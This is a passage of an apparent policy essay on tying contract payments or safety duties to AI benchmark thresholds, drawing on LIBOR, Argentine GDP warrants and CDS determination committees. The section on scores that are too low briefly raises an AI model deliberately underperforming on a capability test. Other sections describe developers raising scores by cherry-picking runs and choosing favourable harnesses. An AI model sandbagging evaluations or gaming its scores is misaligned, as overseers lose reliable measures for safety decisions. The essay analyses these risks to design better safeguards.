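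The criminal cases went differently. A British jury convicted Tom Hayes, a former UBS and Citigroup trader, in 2015, and other convictions followed. On July 23, 2025, the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of Hayes and Carlo Palombo, a former Barclays trader, because the trial judges had told jurors that an estimate influenced by trading interests was automatically not genuine. 5SAH's *Supreme Court Judgment & Central Legal Errors* (2025) explains that the jury should have decided whether the estimates were genuine. Prosecutors chose not to seek a retrial.

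The Court of Appeal quashed five more convictions on October 7, 2026 (Associated Press, *5 traders jailed for rigging key interest rates have their convictions quashed*, 2026). Two days later it quashed the conviction of Christian Bittar, a former Deutsche Bank trader (Harris-Davison, *Former City trader's rate rigging conviction overturned*, 2026). Traders may still have tried to move the rates. The Supreme Court itself thought there was ample evidence on which a properly instructed jury could have convicted Hayes.

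The legal difficulty was that the question banks had to answer could have several true answers. A bank might honestly believe that it could borrow at anything from 2.50% to 2.54%. If it submitted 2.54% because its traders would profit, its answer would be true but self-interested. Hayes and Palombo argued that a US appeals court had treated this as permissible, according to the UK Supreme Court's summary of their case. The same problem arises when an AI developer has several defensible ways to run a test and picks the one that gives the result it wants. A rule against false answers won't prevent this, so the rule has to limit the developer's choice of method.

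The reforms limited that choice more than the prosecutions did. In July 2013, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), an association of market regulators, published 19 principles for financial benchmarks. They call for basing benchmarks on actual transactions where possible and publishing the order in which other data may be used. Firms that submit estimates need to follow a code of conduct and keep records that auditors can check. The administrator must manage conflicts of interest and explain any change in method. Economists have since studied more formally how to make benchmarks resist manipulation.

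The UK also made manipulating LIBOR a specific crime, and later extended the law to other benchmarks. Regulators eventually replaced LIBOR with rates based on real transactions. LIBOR was no longer in use by 2024, according to LexisNexis' *UK Supreme Court quashes Hayes and Palombo LIBOR/Euribor convictions for jury misdirection* (2025).

### A new base year in Argentina

Argentina defaulted on its debt in 2001. When it persuaded most of its lenders to accept much less than it owed them, it gave them securities that would pay if the economy recovered well. The securities paid for any year in which real GDP was above a projected path and grew faster than the path did. For each such year, Argentina owed the holders a total of 5% of the amount by which GDP exceeded the path, up to a lifetime limit.

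The growth condition made this payment all or nothing, although it looks graded. By 2013, Argentina's economy was already well above the path. The path required growth of about 3.2% that year, so holders would have received 5% of the whole excess if the economy had grown 3.3%, and nothing if it had grown 3.1%.

In March 2014, Argentina's statistics office, INDEC, began measuring real GDP in 2004 prices instead of 1993 prices. Changing the base year changes each industry's weight in the total, so it can change the measured growth rate even though the economy is the same. Earlier official estimates had put 2013 growth at about 4.9%, but the new figure was 3.0%, and Argentina made no payment.

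INDEC had good reasons to revise its figures. The International Monetary Fund had censured Argentina in February 2013 for publishing inaccurate data, and INDEC's 1993 base-year prices were badly out of date. But the contract required Argentina to adjust the projected path as well if the base year changed.

Some rounded numbers show why the adjustment mattered. Suppose growth is 5% under the old method and 3% under the new one, and the path requires 3.2%. To cancel the effect of the new method, the required growth has to fall in the same proportion:

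1.032 × (1.03 / 1.05) = 1.012, or 1.2%.

Growth of 3% then exceeds the requirement, just as 5% exceeded 3.2% before. If the requirement stays at 3.2%, the same economy fails the test.

Four investment funds sued in London over the securities issued in euros. In April 2023, the High Court ruled that Argentina had not adjusted the path as the contract required and owed about €1.33 billion to all the holders of those securities, including about €643 million to the four funds, plus interest. The Court of Appeal upheld the ruling in 2024, and the UK Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal that October. In New York, a judge dismissed claims by holders of the dollar securities in 2024 because they hadn't followed the contract's procedure for suing.

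The London ruling depended on the meaning of the adjustment clause, so the funds could win without proving that INDEC had changed the base year to avoid a payment. This helped them, because the change was overdue, which would have been a good defense against an accusation of bad faith. The ruling produced no general reform like the IOSCO principles or the ISDA amendment.

### What the disputes have in common

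In four of the five disputes, a large payment depended on a single threshold, and a party with money at stake had control over whether it was met. Even a little control can then be worth a lot. Making a late approval one percentage point more likely would have reduced Bristol Myers's expected payment by $64 million. The contract therefore gave the company a strong reason to care less about speed, which might affect hundreds of small decisions without anyone planning a delay. This incentive doesn't show that the company actually made a late approval more likely.

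Payments tied to LIBOR had no threshold and rose and fell continuously with the rate. This reduced what a bank could gain from one small change, but banks could still profit from manipulation because they made their estimates every day and the contracts were enormous. Splitting a payment into steps therefore helps most when the interested party has only a few chances to influence the measure.

GSO's plan for Hovnanian shows that a party with money at stake can also buy the cooperation of whoever controls the trigger. Hovnanian had no stake in the swaps, so a seller who examined only the company's incentives would have seen little danger. GSO gave it a reason to cooperate by offering cheaper loans. An outsider who had bet on an AI capability being declared by a certain date could similarly offer the developer something in return for declaring it in time.

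No one in the five disputes alleged that anyone had corrupted the body making the final decision. The FDA was independent of the drug and robot makers, but it could approve a product only after its maker submitted it, so J&J could miss its milestones without trying to influence the FDA.

Bristol Myers and J&J had both promised to make an effort, and such promises are useful but slow to enforce. Even with internal documents that showed J&J's thinking, the Auris shareholders waited almost seven years from the sale for a final judgment. Contract damages are also meant to compensate the injured side, not to punish the other. If a company owes $1 billion and has a 50% chance of losing in court, refusing to pay costs it $500 million on average, plus legal fees and interest. Missing the milestone can therefore still be cheaper, unless the contract adds a penalty that courts will enforce or the company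 fears for its reputation.

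## Can AI capability tests support a payment or a legal duty?

A contract that pays when an AI model reaches a test score gives the developer much the same control that Johnson & Johnson had over its robots' milestones. The developer builds the model and often chooses which version to test, the test settings and which results to publish.

### How a score is produced

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard math problems, is a good example because its procedure is public. Its hardest tier, Tier 4, has 43 problems, 41 of them private. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model receives each problem with a fixed prompt and can run Python code. It has to submit an answer once it has used 660,000 tokens, and the session ends at 1,000,000. A correct answer scores one point, and a wrong or missing answer scores zero.

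Each of the 41 problems is worth about 2.4 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra's reported score of 97.6% matches 40 correct answers. A contract that triggered a $1 billion payment at 90% would require 37, so a model that solved 36 would fall one problem short.

| Step | What someone has to choose | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | The questions, and which of them stay secret | The benchmark's owner |
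| Model version | The exact saved version of the model | **The developer** |
| Elicitation | The prompt, tools, memory, reasoning effort and number of attempts | Whoever runs the test, often **the developer** |
| Scoring | What counts as correct, and what to do about faulty questions | The benchmark's owner, or **the developer** on its internal tests |
| Report | Which results to publish, and when to revise them | **The developer**, for its own launch pages and system cards |

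Honest mistakes in a test can also decide whether a payment is made. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch found in January 2026 that its grader had mishandled one Tier 4 problem and that another was badly stated, and it adjusted several models' published scores. In May, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If the right answer had counted as wrong on a third of the problems, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 67%, and a contract that required 90% on the old version might never have paid, however good the model became.

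### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple computer games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and scores higher for using fewer actions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its tools and manages its memory.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirms both scores reported in the press, 62.7% and 99.9%, and gives the full results. With the standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The "Provider Adapter" used features of OpenAI's interface to preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations.

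| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Points the adapter added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two famous figures come from different effort levels. The adapter also reduced the cost at every level, from about $26,000 to about $17,000 at maximum effort. One of these twelve results would have triggered payment under a contract with a 99% threshold.

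OpenAI put the 99.9% figure in the opening paragraph of its launch page. Many reports then compared it with the 7.8% that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored with the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site made this mistake too and points out that the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a huge improvement.

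OpenAI had a reasonable case for the adapter. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation grew long. Sol therefore had to work out each game again at every move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the conversations, as it does in its own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

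The right figure for a contract depends on what the payment is for. An investor who wants to know what customers can do with the model should use the adapter figure, because any customer can turn on the same features. The standard figure is better for comparing the capability of two developers' models, since both are tested under the same conditions. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, so the standard figure could also be reasonable for a contract about general intelligence.

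A safety duty should depend on the highest score that any realistic setup produces, because someone who wanted to misuse the model would use the strongest setup they could find. A better harness can make even that score out of date without any change to the model. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, but cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

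The word "human-level" wouldn't settle the choice either. People can solve all of the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public set because most players waste some actions. Astra's 62.7% is above that average but well below a perfect score.

### How a developer can raise a score

A model can do well on a test because it was trained on the questions or very similar ones. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) found that the reasoning of leading models still depended on how much relevant knowledge they had learned. Keeping the questions private helps prevent leaks, but a developer can still train on similar material.

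In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured this effect for Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. They trained versions of a model on different amounts of data from the site, then tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar questions. Raising the share of Arena data in the training mix from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that a fixed set of 500 questions graded by a language model isn't the same as live voting. That is a fair defense of the website, but a contract would probably use a fixed set of questions.

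A developer can also test many versions and publish the best result. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. To measure how much this can help, they entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

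LMArena disputes how much this matters. The margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the gap could easily be chance. LMArena estimates the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks as new votes come in. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard. Their simulated gains are also less convincing than their live experiment, because in one place the paper reports a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions, and in another about 50 points for 20. But both sides agree that picking the best of several noisy results raises the score at least temporarily, and a contract might require only one good result.

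Suppose a model's true score is 88%, the threshold is 90%, and results vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points. One run has about a 16% chance of reaching the threshold. The chance that at least one of ten runs reaches it is

1 − 0.841^10 = 0.82.

The ten runs would cost $260,000 at $26,000 each, which is roughly what Astra's best standard result cost. If $1 billion depended on the result, the nine extra runs would be worth about $660 million to the developer. Requiring one fresh run afterward would cut the chance of an undeserved payment from 82% to about 13%.

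The published number can also change after the test. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the GPT-6 Astra launch page and found that OpenAI had altered five measures within hours. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and later back. A cybersecurity score for GPT-5.6 Sol doubled to 11.5% because OpenAI had used a reasoning level that it doesn't sell.

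On FrontierMath Tier 4, Astra stayed at 97.6% while the listed score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. A hypothetical bonus for leading every rival by 15 points would have been due for only part of one evening, because Astra's lead was 9.8 points at 2:23 p.m., 19.6 points by 5:17 p.m. and 14.6 points the next day.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, harness and run, and that it had made the changes to give its best estimate. The record is consistent with that explanation, since some of the changes helped Anthropic's models, according to The Next Web, and OpenAI reversed several of the ones that helped its own. But even an honest developer shouldn't be able to edit the number that determines whether it gets paid.

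A further problem with FrontierMath is that OpenAI paid for much of it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, owns them and has the solutions to all but a holdout set of 50. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know OpenAI was involved, and Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose it. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported its o3 model's score accurately, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the holdout set.

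None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. The arrangement would still be unacceptable in a contract, partly because Epoch can't share the commissioned questions with anyone else unless OpenAI agrees in writing. If OpenAI were the developer in the engineer contract, the investor would need its permission to check the test.

### Scores that are too low

A model may also do worse on a test than it could, either because its developer wants a low score or because the model itself holds back. The history of ARC-AGI-3 suggests that outsiders could easily miss this. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 recorded attempts by GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. OpenAI looked at similar records for Sol and at first agreed that the model didn't seem very bright. It traced much of the problem to the harness only after looking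 further.

That was an accident. OpenAI investigated because the score made its model look bad and didn't fit the model's success on open problems in mathematics. A developer hoping to stay below a safety threshold would have had no reason to investigate, so the low score would probably have stood for longer. Comparing a model's results across many tests can expose a suspicious gap, but it can't show whether the cause is the settings, a real weakness or a deliberate choice.

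### What happens to a five-year contract

Benchmarks also stop being useful once most good models get nearly full marks. In August 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the other forecasters on the panel. Todd (2026) concedes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Some of the increase may come from Epoch's corrections to the problems.

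Suppose an investor had signed a five-year contract that August, promising to pay $1 billion when a model reached 90%. A straight line between Todd's two forecasts passes 90% in mid-2030, so the investor would have expected to pay near the end of the contract. At 8% annual interest, $1 billion due in five years is worth about $681 million at signing. The payment would actually have come due after about 13 months. If we round that down to one year, the payment would have been worth about $926 million at signing, or $245 million more than the investor expected.

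The contract would then have had almost four years left to run, with a test that could no longer distinguish between good models. If it had required a further payment for each ten-point improvement, no more payments could have come due, because fewer than ten points remained on the scale. If it had imposed a safety duty at 90%, nearly every new leading model would have triggered that duty, including many that were no more dangerous than their predecessors.

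Better forecasting might not solve this. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that a different group's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, which was almost exactly right. But that forecast covered only one year, and the same group's forecast for a hacking benchmark was 20 points too low.

ARC-AGI-3 saturated even faster. ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, and by September Astra had a nearly perfect score with the adapter. At that rate, a five-year contract would need about ten successive tests, and the parties would have to argue again over what to measure each time they replaced one. With the standard harness, scores still had room to rise in September, so the choice of harness affects how long a benchmark stays useful as well as who passes it.

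### One model, several verdicts

A drafter who wrote "AGI" into the contract instead of a test score would still have to choose a test for AGI. AGI Society compared GPT-6 Astra with many proposed tests of general intelligence, and the results conflict.

Astra did better than people on ARC-AGI-3's measure of how efficiently a player learns a new game. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize declined to call this AGI because its games have fixed rules and clear goals. Alan Turing's imitation game tests whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. AGI Society could cite evidence for this test only from earlier GPT models, so Astra has no result of its own.

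OpenAI's charter sets an economic standard, but according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article, OpenAI didn't report a score for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks. Its reported scores include 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores suggest that Astra is very useful but still fails often.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage have proposed ten varied tasks and would take success on eight of them as strong evidence of general intelligence. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published the day the model came out, Marcus (2026) called it impressive but expected "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world.

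A developer that would be paid for AGI should therefore argue for the games, and whoever had to pay should argue for the ten tasks. AGI Society also warns against crediting Astra with other systems' achievements. A more capable internal OpenAI model produced the company's proof on a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and Astra only helped to formalize and verify it. A contract that requires payment when "OpenAI's AI" reaches a milestone would cover both systems, while one that names a released model would not.

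### Four measures a contract could use

The number of operations used in training is easier to verify than any test score, but it is a poor guide to what a model can do. That leaves four main candidates.

| Measure | What it captures | Who can move it | How stable it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single benchmark | One narrow skill under fixed conditions | The developer, through training and elicitation; the owner, through corrections | Often useful for a year or less |
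| A combined index | General ability across many tests | The index's operator; the developer, with more effort | Outlasts single tests, but past scores can change |
| Length of tasks completed | How long a job a model can finish reliably | The tester, through its choice of tasks; the developer, through elicitation | No upper limit, but long tasks are expensive to measure |
| Real economic results | What customers will pay for or employers will accept | The developer, through prices and accounts; customers | Keeps its meaning for years, but arrives late |

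A single benchmark can support a payment if the stakes are modest and the period is short. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams in ARC Prize's own competition shared a $150,000 bonus for passing 85% on the private version of ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles. The organizer kept the questions private and required winning programs to be open source and able to run offline, so the teams had few ways to influence the result except by writing a better program. The previous year's winning score was 24%, which shows how quickly a threshold can go from very hard to easy.

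The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which comes from educational testing and lets researchers compare students who took different exams. In its usual form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. If a is 0.1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, one that is 10 points better should score 73%, and one that is 20 points better should score 88%. When most models have mastered an easy benchmark, the harder ones still separate them.

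A developer would have to improve a model's results on many tests to raise its index score much, although the score is easier to raise if the model has results on only a few. The greater risk is that a model's score can change without any action by the developer, because Epoch AI estimates all the scores together and new data on other models can shift it. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, and has only a "rough plan" to keep the scale fixed, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. A model at 169 could therefore cross a 170-point threshold months after its last test.

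Indexes also rank the same models differently. GPT-6 Astra scored two points above Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index, as Lee reported. According to The Next Web, Astra scored five points below Fable 5.1 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, level with the model Astra replaced. Artificial Analysis released a harder version of its index the following day.

An index is especially awkward for a threshold based on human performance. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and little better than chance on specialist science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single number can't show that people do better than those models on one kind of test and worse on the other.

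METR's time horizon uses a more intuitive unit, the time a task takes skilled people. METR times people on a range of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks and estimates how long a task the model can complete with a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Most forecasters expected the 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but a model reached it in April, according to Todd. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year.

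If Todd is right, the horizon doubles about every eight months. From three hours in April 2026, it would reach a 40-hour working week after 3.7 doublings, in about October 2028. This steady growth limits the effect of measurement errors. An estimate that was 25% too low would delay a declaration by a little over three months, whereas faulty questions can keep a benchmark score slightly below a threshold indefinitely. But measuring a 40-hour horizon would require paying engineers to spend a week on each of many test tasks. The tasks also need clear criteria for success, which much of an engineer's work doesn't have.

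Using economic results removes the need to show that a test resembles real work. But prices, competitors and accounting can all change those results, as they could with OpenAI's old $100 billion profit definition. Economic results can also be hard to predict. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had $100 billion by July. That error is much smaller than Todd's error of more than three years on FrontierMath.

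For the engineer contract, the best of these measures would be a narrow economic one, such as the share of real tasks whose results an outside employer accepts. This is closer than a math score to what the investor wants to buy, and a developer that trained its model to satisfy more employers would mostly be improving the product. A safety duty can't wait for evidence from real use, because the first proof that a model can break into a power company's computers might be a blackout. The duty has to depend on tests, despite their faults, and an inconclusive result should count against the developer.

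## Who should decide that a threshold has been reached?

Even with a good measure, someone has to decide whether the threshold has been reached. Suppose the engineer contract paid out once outside employers accepted 90% of a model's work. If an employer accepted a program on Monday and found a serious bug in it on Friday, someone would have to rule on whether the acceptance still counted. The parties could choose from eight kinds of decider.

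| Decider | Speed | Expertise | Exposure to the outcome | Means of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Days | Highest, including unpublished results | Direct | A lawsuit, unless the contract offers something quicker |
| Its counterparty | Days or weeks | Depends on the access the developer gives | Direct, in the opposite direction | The same |
| Calculation agent | Days | Enough to apply an agreed formula | Low, apart from wanting to be hired again | Usually only correction of obvious errors |
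| Expert panel | Weeks or months | High | Depends on members' shares, grants and employers | Narrow review by a court |
| Committee of market participants | Days or weeks | High on contracts, variable on AI | Often direct | Outside reviewers, if the rules provide them |
| Vote of token holders | Days | Unknown, since voters can be anonymous | Can be direct and hidden | Further rounds of voting |
| Regulator | Months | Depends on budget and access | No payment, but political pressure | Courts |
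| Court | Years | Low on AI, so judges rely on witnesses | Very low | Higher courts |

If either party decides alone, the other has little reason to accept the answer. A declaration by one party works better as a first step. The developer gives notice, the investor has 30 days to object, and only a disputed notice goes to a third party.

A calculation agent suits a contract that leaves nothing to interpret, such as the pandemic bonds, where AIR Worldwide only had to apply a formula. A regulator with the right powers can force a developer to hand over a model for testing, which a private panel can do only if the contract allows it. But regulators make findings for their own purposes and won't hurry a finding just because a private payment depends on it, as happened to the holders of Celgene's contingent rights. Courts have the least to gain from the answer, but Auris's former shareholders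 waited almost seven years for a decision, and an AI model would be long out of date by then.

### Traders who rule on their own market

For credit default swaps like those in the Hovnanian dispute, committees decide whether a company or government has had a credit event. ISDA set up these Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees after the 2008 financial crisis. Each ruling covers the whole market, so two traders with identical swaps can't get different answers, and clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers, can treat the swaps alike.

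Each committee had 15 voting firms in 2016, ten dealers and five investors (ISDA, 2016). At least 80% of the members, or 12 of 15, have to agree that a credit event has occurred, so the ten dealers need at least two investors to vote with them. ISDA (2012) describes the 80% requirement as a safeguard against either the buyers or the sellers of protection.

Any four members can block a finding, but the question then goes to three outside reviewers. The reviewers decide by majority, but if more than 60% of the committee favored one answer, they must be unanimous to reject it. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Amendment to Section 4 (External Review)* (2020) lists the questions the reviewers can hear, including whether a credit event occurred and which bonds count in the auction that sets the payout. GlobalCapital's *ISDA overhaul is grounds for dancing in the street* reports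 that the committee couldn't reach 80% agreement on one such question, whether a government intervention had triggered the swaps on Novo Banco, a Portuguese bank.

Committee members may own the swaps they rule on. An older article, GlobalCapital's *Do Credit Event Decisions Need Conflict Of Interest Guidelines?*, found that ISDA had no explicit rules on such conflicts at the time and relied on the supermajority and on public voting. The committees do publish how each firm voted, as in the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Determinations Committee Decision* from October 2020, which lists votes on changes to the rules. But a published vote reveals bias only to people who already know which swaps the firm held.

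In late 2023, ISDA hired the law firm Linklaters to review the committees but asked it not to examine the substance of any decision, so the review (Linklaters, 2024) can't show whether a conflict of interest ever changed one. The trade publication IFR reported a complaint at an ISDA forum that a committee "marks its own homework" (*CDS panel set to add independent committee*, 2025). According to IFR, Linklaters recommended fairly small changes, chiefly an independent body to oversee the committees.

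ISDA created the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee in July 2025. It can change the determinations committees' rules but takes no part in their findings (Ashurst, *ISDA Publishes Charter for CDDC Governance Committee*). ISDA's *Strengthening DC Governance* (2025) reports support for adding up to three independent members and requiring reasons for every important decision, but both changes still needed detailed proposals and a vote. In June 2026, ISDA and the Governance Committee chose S&P Global to administer the process (Mondo Visione, *ISDA And The Credit Derivatives Governance Committee Select S&P Global*, 2026).

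The new body took rule-making away from the committees but left trading firms to decide whether a threshold had been reached. In *Credit derivatives need to get real, ditch conflict of interest accusations*, Mullin (2025) wanted regulators to take charge instead.

A similar committee of AI developers would be less protected against self-interested voting. Every swap has a buyer and a seller, so a committee of traders will usually include firms on both sides, and under the 80% rule a decision requires some of them to vote against their own interest. Most developers would share an interest in finding that a safety threshold had not been reached. All 15 could vote that no model had reached it, and their unanimity would make the result look more convincing than it was.

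### A vote of token holders

On Polymarket, a prediction market, people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. To settle a market, someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, and others can challenge the proposal by posting their own. If the dispute continues, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on the outcome, as The Defiant's *Polymarket Caught in Crossfire Over Zelenskyy Suit Bet* describes.

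The system rewards voters for siding with the majority, on the theory that strangers who can't coordinate will find the truth the easiest answer to agree on. But a voter who thinks the answer is yes, and expects the largest holders to vote no, does better by voting no.

Two disputes in 2025 damaged trust in these votes. In March, a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States resolved as yes, although neither country had confirmed a deal. Many users suspected that one large holder had swung the vote. Polymarket admitted that the market had resolved too early but let the result stand and refused refunds.

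The other dispute was about whether President Volodymyr Zelensky had worn a suit. In June he wore a dark jacket and matching trousers to a NATO dinner, and several news outlets called the outfit a suit. The token holders decided it wasn't one. This was consistent with their ruling on a similar outfit in May, but the contract hadn't defined "suit".

The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* points out that traders had exchanged $242 million in this market, while all UMA tokens were worth $95 million. The comparison exaggerates the danger, because trading volume counts the same shares again each time they change hands. The concentration of votes is more worrying, because the ten largest voters held about 30% of the tokens that usually take part. If everyone else split evenly, those ten could decide the result 65% to 35% by voting together.

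In August 2025, UMA token holders voted to let only a list of experienced users propose outcomes on Polymarket. This should reduce premature proposals like the one about the minerals deal. It wouldn't have helped with the suit, because anyone could still dispute a proposal and token holders had the final vote. In September, Polymarket began settling some markets on asset prices with an automatic data feed, which avoids a vote when a reliable number is available.

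A token vote would be a bad way to settle the engineer contract, because an investor could profit from buying a majority. With all the tokens valued at $95 million, just over half would cost about $48 million at the listed price. Buying that many would drive the price up, perhaps several times over, and the tokens might be worthless after a scandal. An investor trying to avoid a $1 billion payment could still save far more than they spent.

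### A two-year wait and a one-month review

The Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offers $1 million for the solution of each of seven famous problems. Under the institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a solution must appear in a suitable publication, normally a refereed one. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept the solution. Once these conditions are met, the institute decides whether to appoint a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the field, to examine it.

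Clay makes the final decision at every stage. It keeps its deliberations secret for 50 years unless its boards agree to release them, and it doesn't explain its decisions to the people whose work it judges. It also refuses direct submissions and requests for recognition, which makes lobbying harder.

Clay pays the prize and decides in secret whether to award it. This is less alarming than it would normally be because Clay has already set the money aside and would embarrass itself by refusing a proof that everyone else accepts. Also, mathematicians who won't receive any of the prize do most of the checking during the waiting period.

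Waiting two years works for a proof because the proof doesn't change while people examine it. But an AI developer would probably replace its model several times in that time, and a safety duty that started two years late would be of little use.

A much faster review took place in late 2026. On October 26, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" for its new results. Five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by Nobel laureate David Gross, reviewed the proof and accepted it in November. One of them, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written Clay's official description of the problem. The proof can't earn Clay's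 prize by itself because Clay pays only for complete solutions, and the other half of the problem, the "mass gap", was still open in late November.

A program called Lean had already checked every step of the proof. The committee had to find out whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was really Yang–Mills. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work the proof rests on.

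The committee withheld the proof while checking it. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), a group of mathematicians, objected that there was "no scientific reason" for further delay once the Lean version was complete, in a statement quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026). The weak theorem is good evidence against that objection, since the committee found the problem after the Lean version was complete. But the committee conceded that a group shouldn't set the delay policy that it applies. On November 25, it released all of OpenAI's remaining material, marked as unassessed. ISDA had separated making rules from making findings for much the same reason.

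The committee's work is good evidence that five specialists can judge a difficult technical claim in a month. But no payment depended on their answer, so it doesn't show how they would behave with $1 billion at stake.

### How courts treat an expert's finding

A contract can send a dispute to an arbitrator or to an expert. Arbitration is like a private trial, in which both sides present their cases under rules set partly by statute. Courts in more than 170 countries will enforce the result under the New York Convention of 1958.

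An expert's authority comes only from the contract. The expert can investigate independently and needn't hold a hearing unless the contract requires one, so the process is usually faster and cheaper. But if the loser refuses to pay, the winner generally has to sue for breach of contract.

Delaware's courts decide whether a contract calls for an expert or an arbitrator by looking at how much authority it gives the decider. The contract's own label doesn't always settle this. Authority over a narrow factual question, such as how much profit a company made, suggests an expert, while power to decide legal claims suggests an arbitrator. An expert would therefore be well suited to decide whether a model has passed 90% of a set of tasks, while an arbitrator or a court would be better suited to decide whether the developer has breached its duty to test the model fairly.

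English courts won't set aside an expert's finding merely because it is wrong. The challenger generally has to show fraud, collusion, actual bias or a material departure from the expert's instructions. Many contracts add "manifest error" as a ground, which covers mistakes so obvious that no one could reasonably defend them.

The rule about instructions can produce odd results. In Veba Oil v Petrotrade (2001), a gasoil contract required the inspector to measure density by a particular standard method, but the inspector used a newer and more accurate one. The Court of Appeal held that the finding didn't bind the parties, because they had agreed to the other method.

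An AI panel could easily make the same mistake by using a better harness than the one the contract names. The loser could then have the finding set aside, even though it describes the model more accurately. The Yang–Mills committee was free to write stronger tests because no contract limited it. If OpenAI had failed those tests and lost a payment, it would have had a good argument that the committee had changed the terms. A contract therefore has to give the panel explicit power to replace a faulty test and specify when it can do so.

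Courts are also stricter about conflicts of interest for arbitrators than for experts. In England, a reasonable appearance of bias can disqualify an arbitrator, while someone challenging an expert has had to prove actual bias. A court might not undo a finding because a panelist owned shares in the developer, so the contract needs its own rule against panelists owning such shares.

### Who appoints the panel, and who pays

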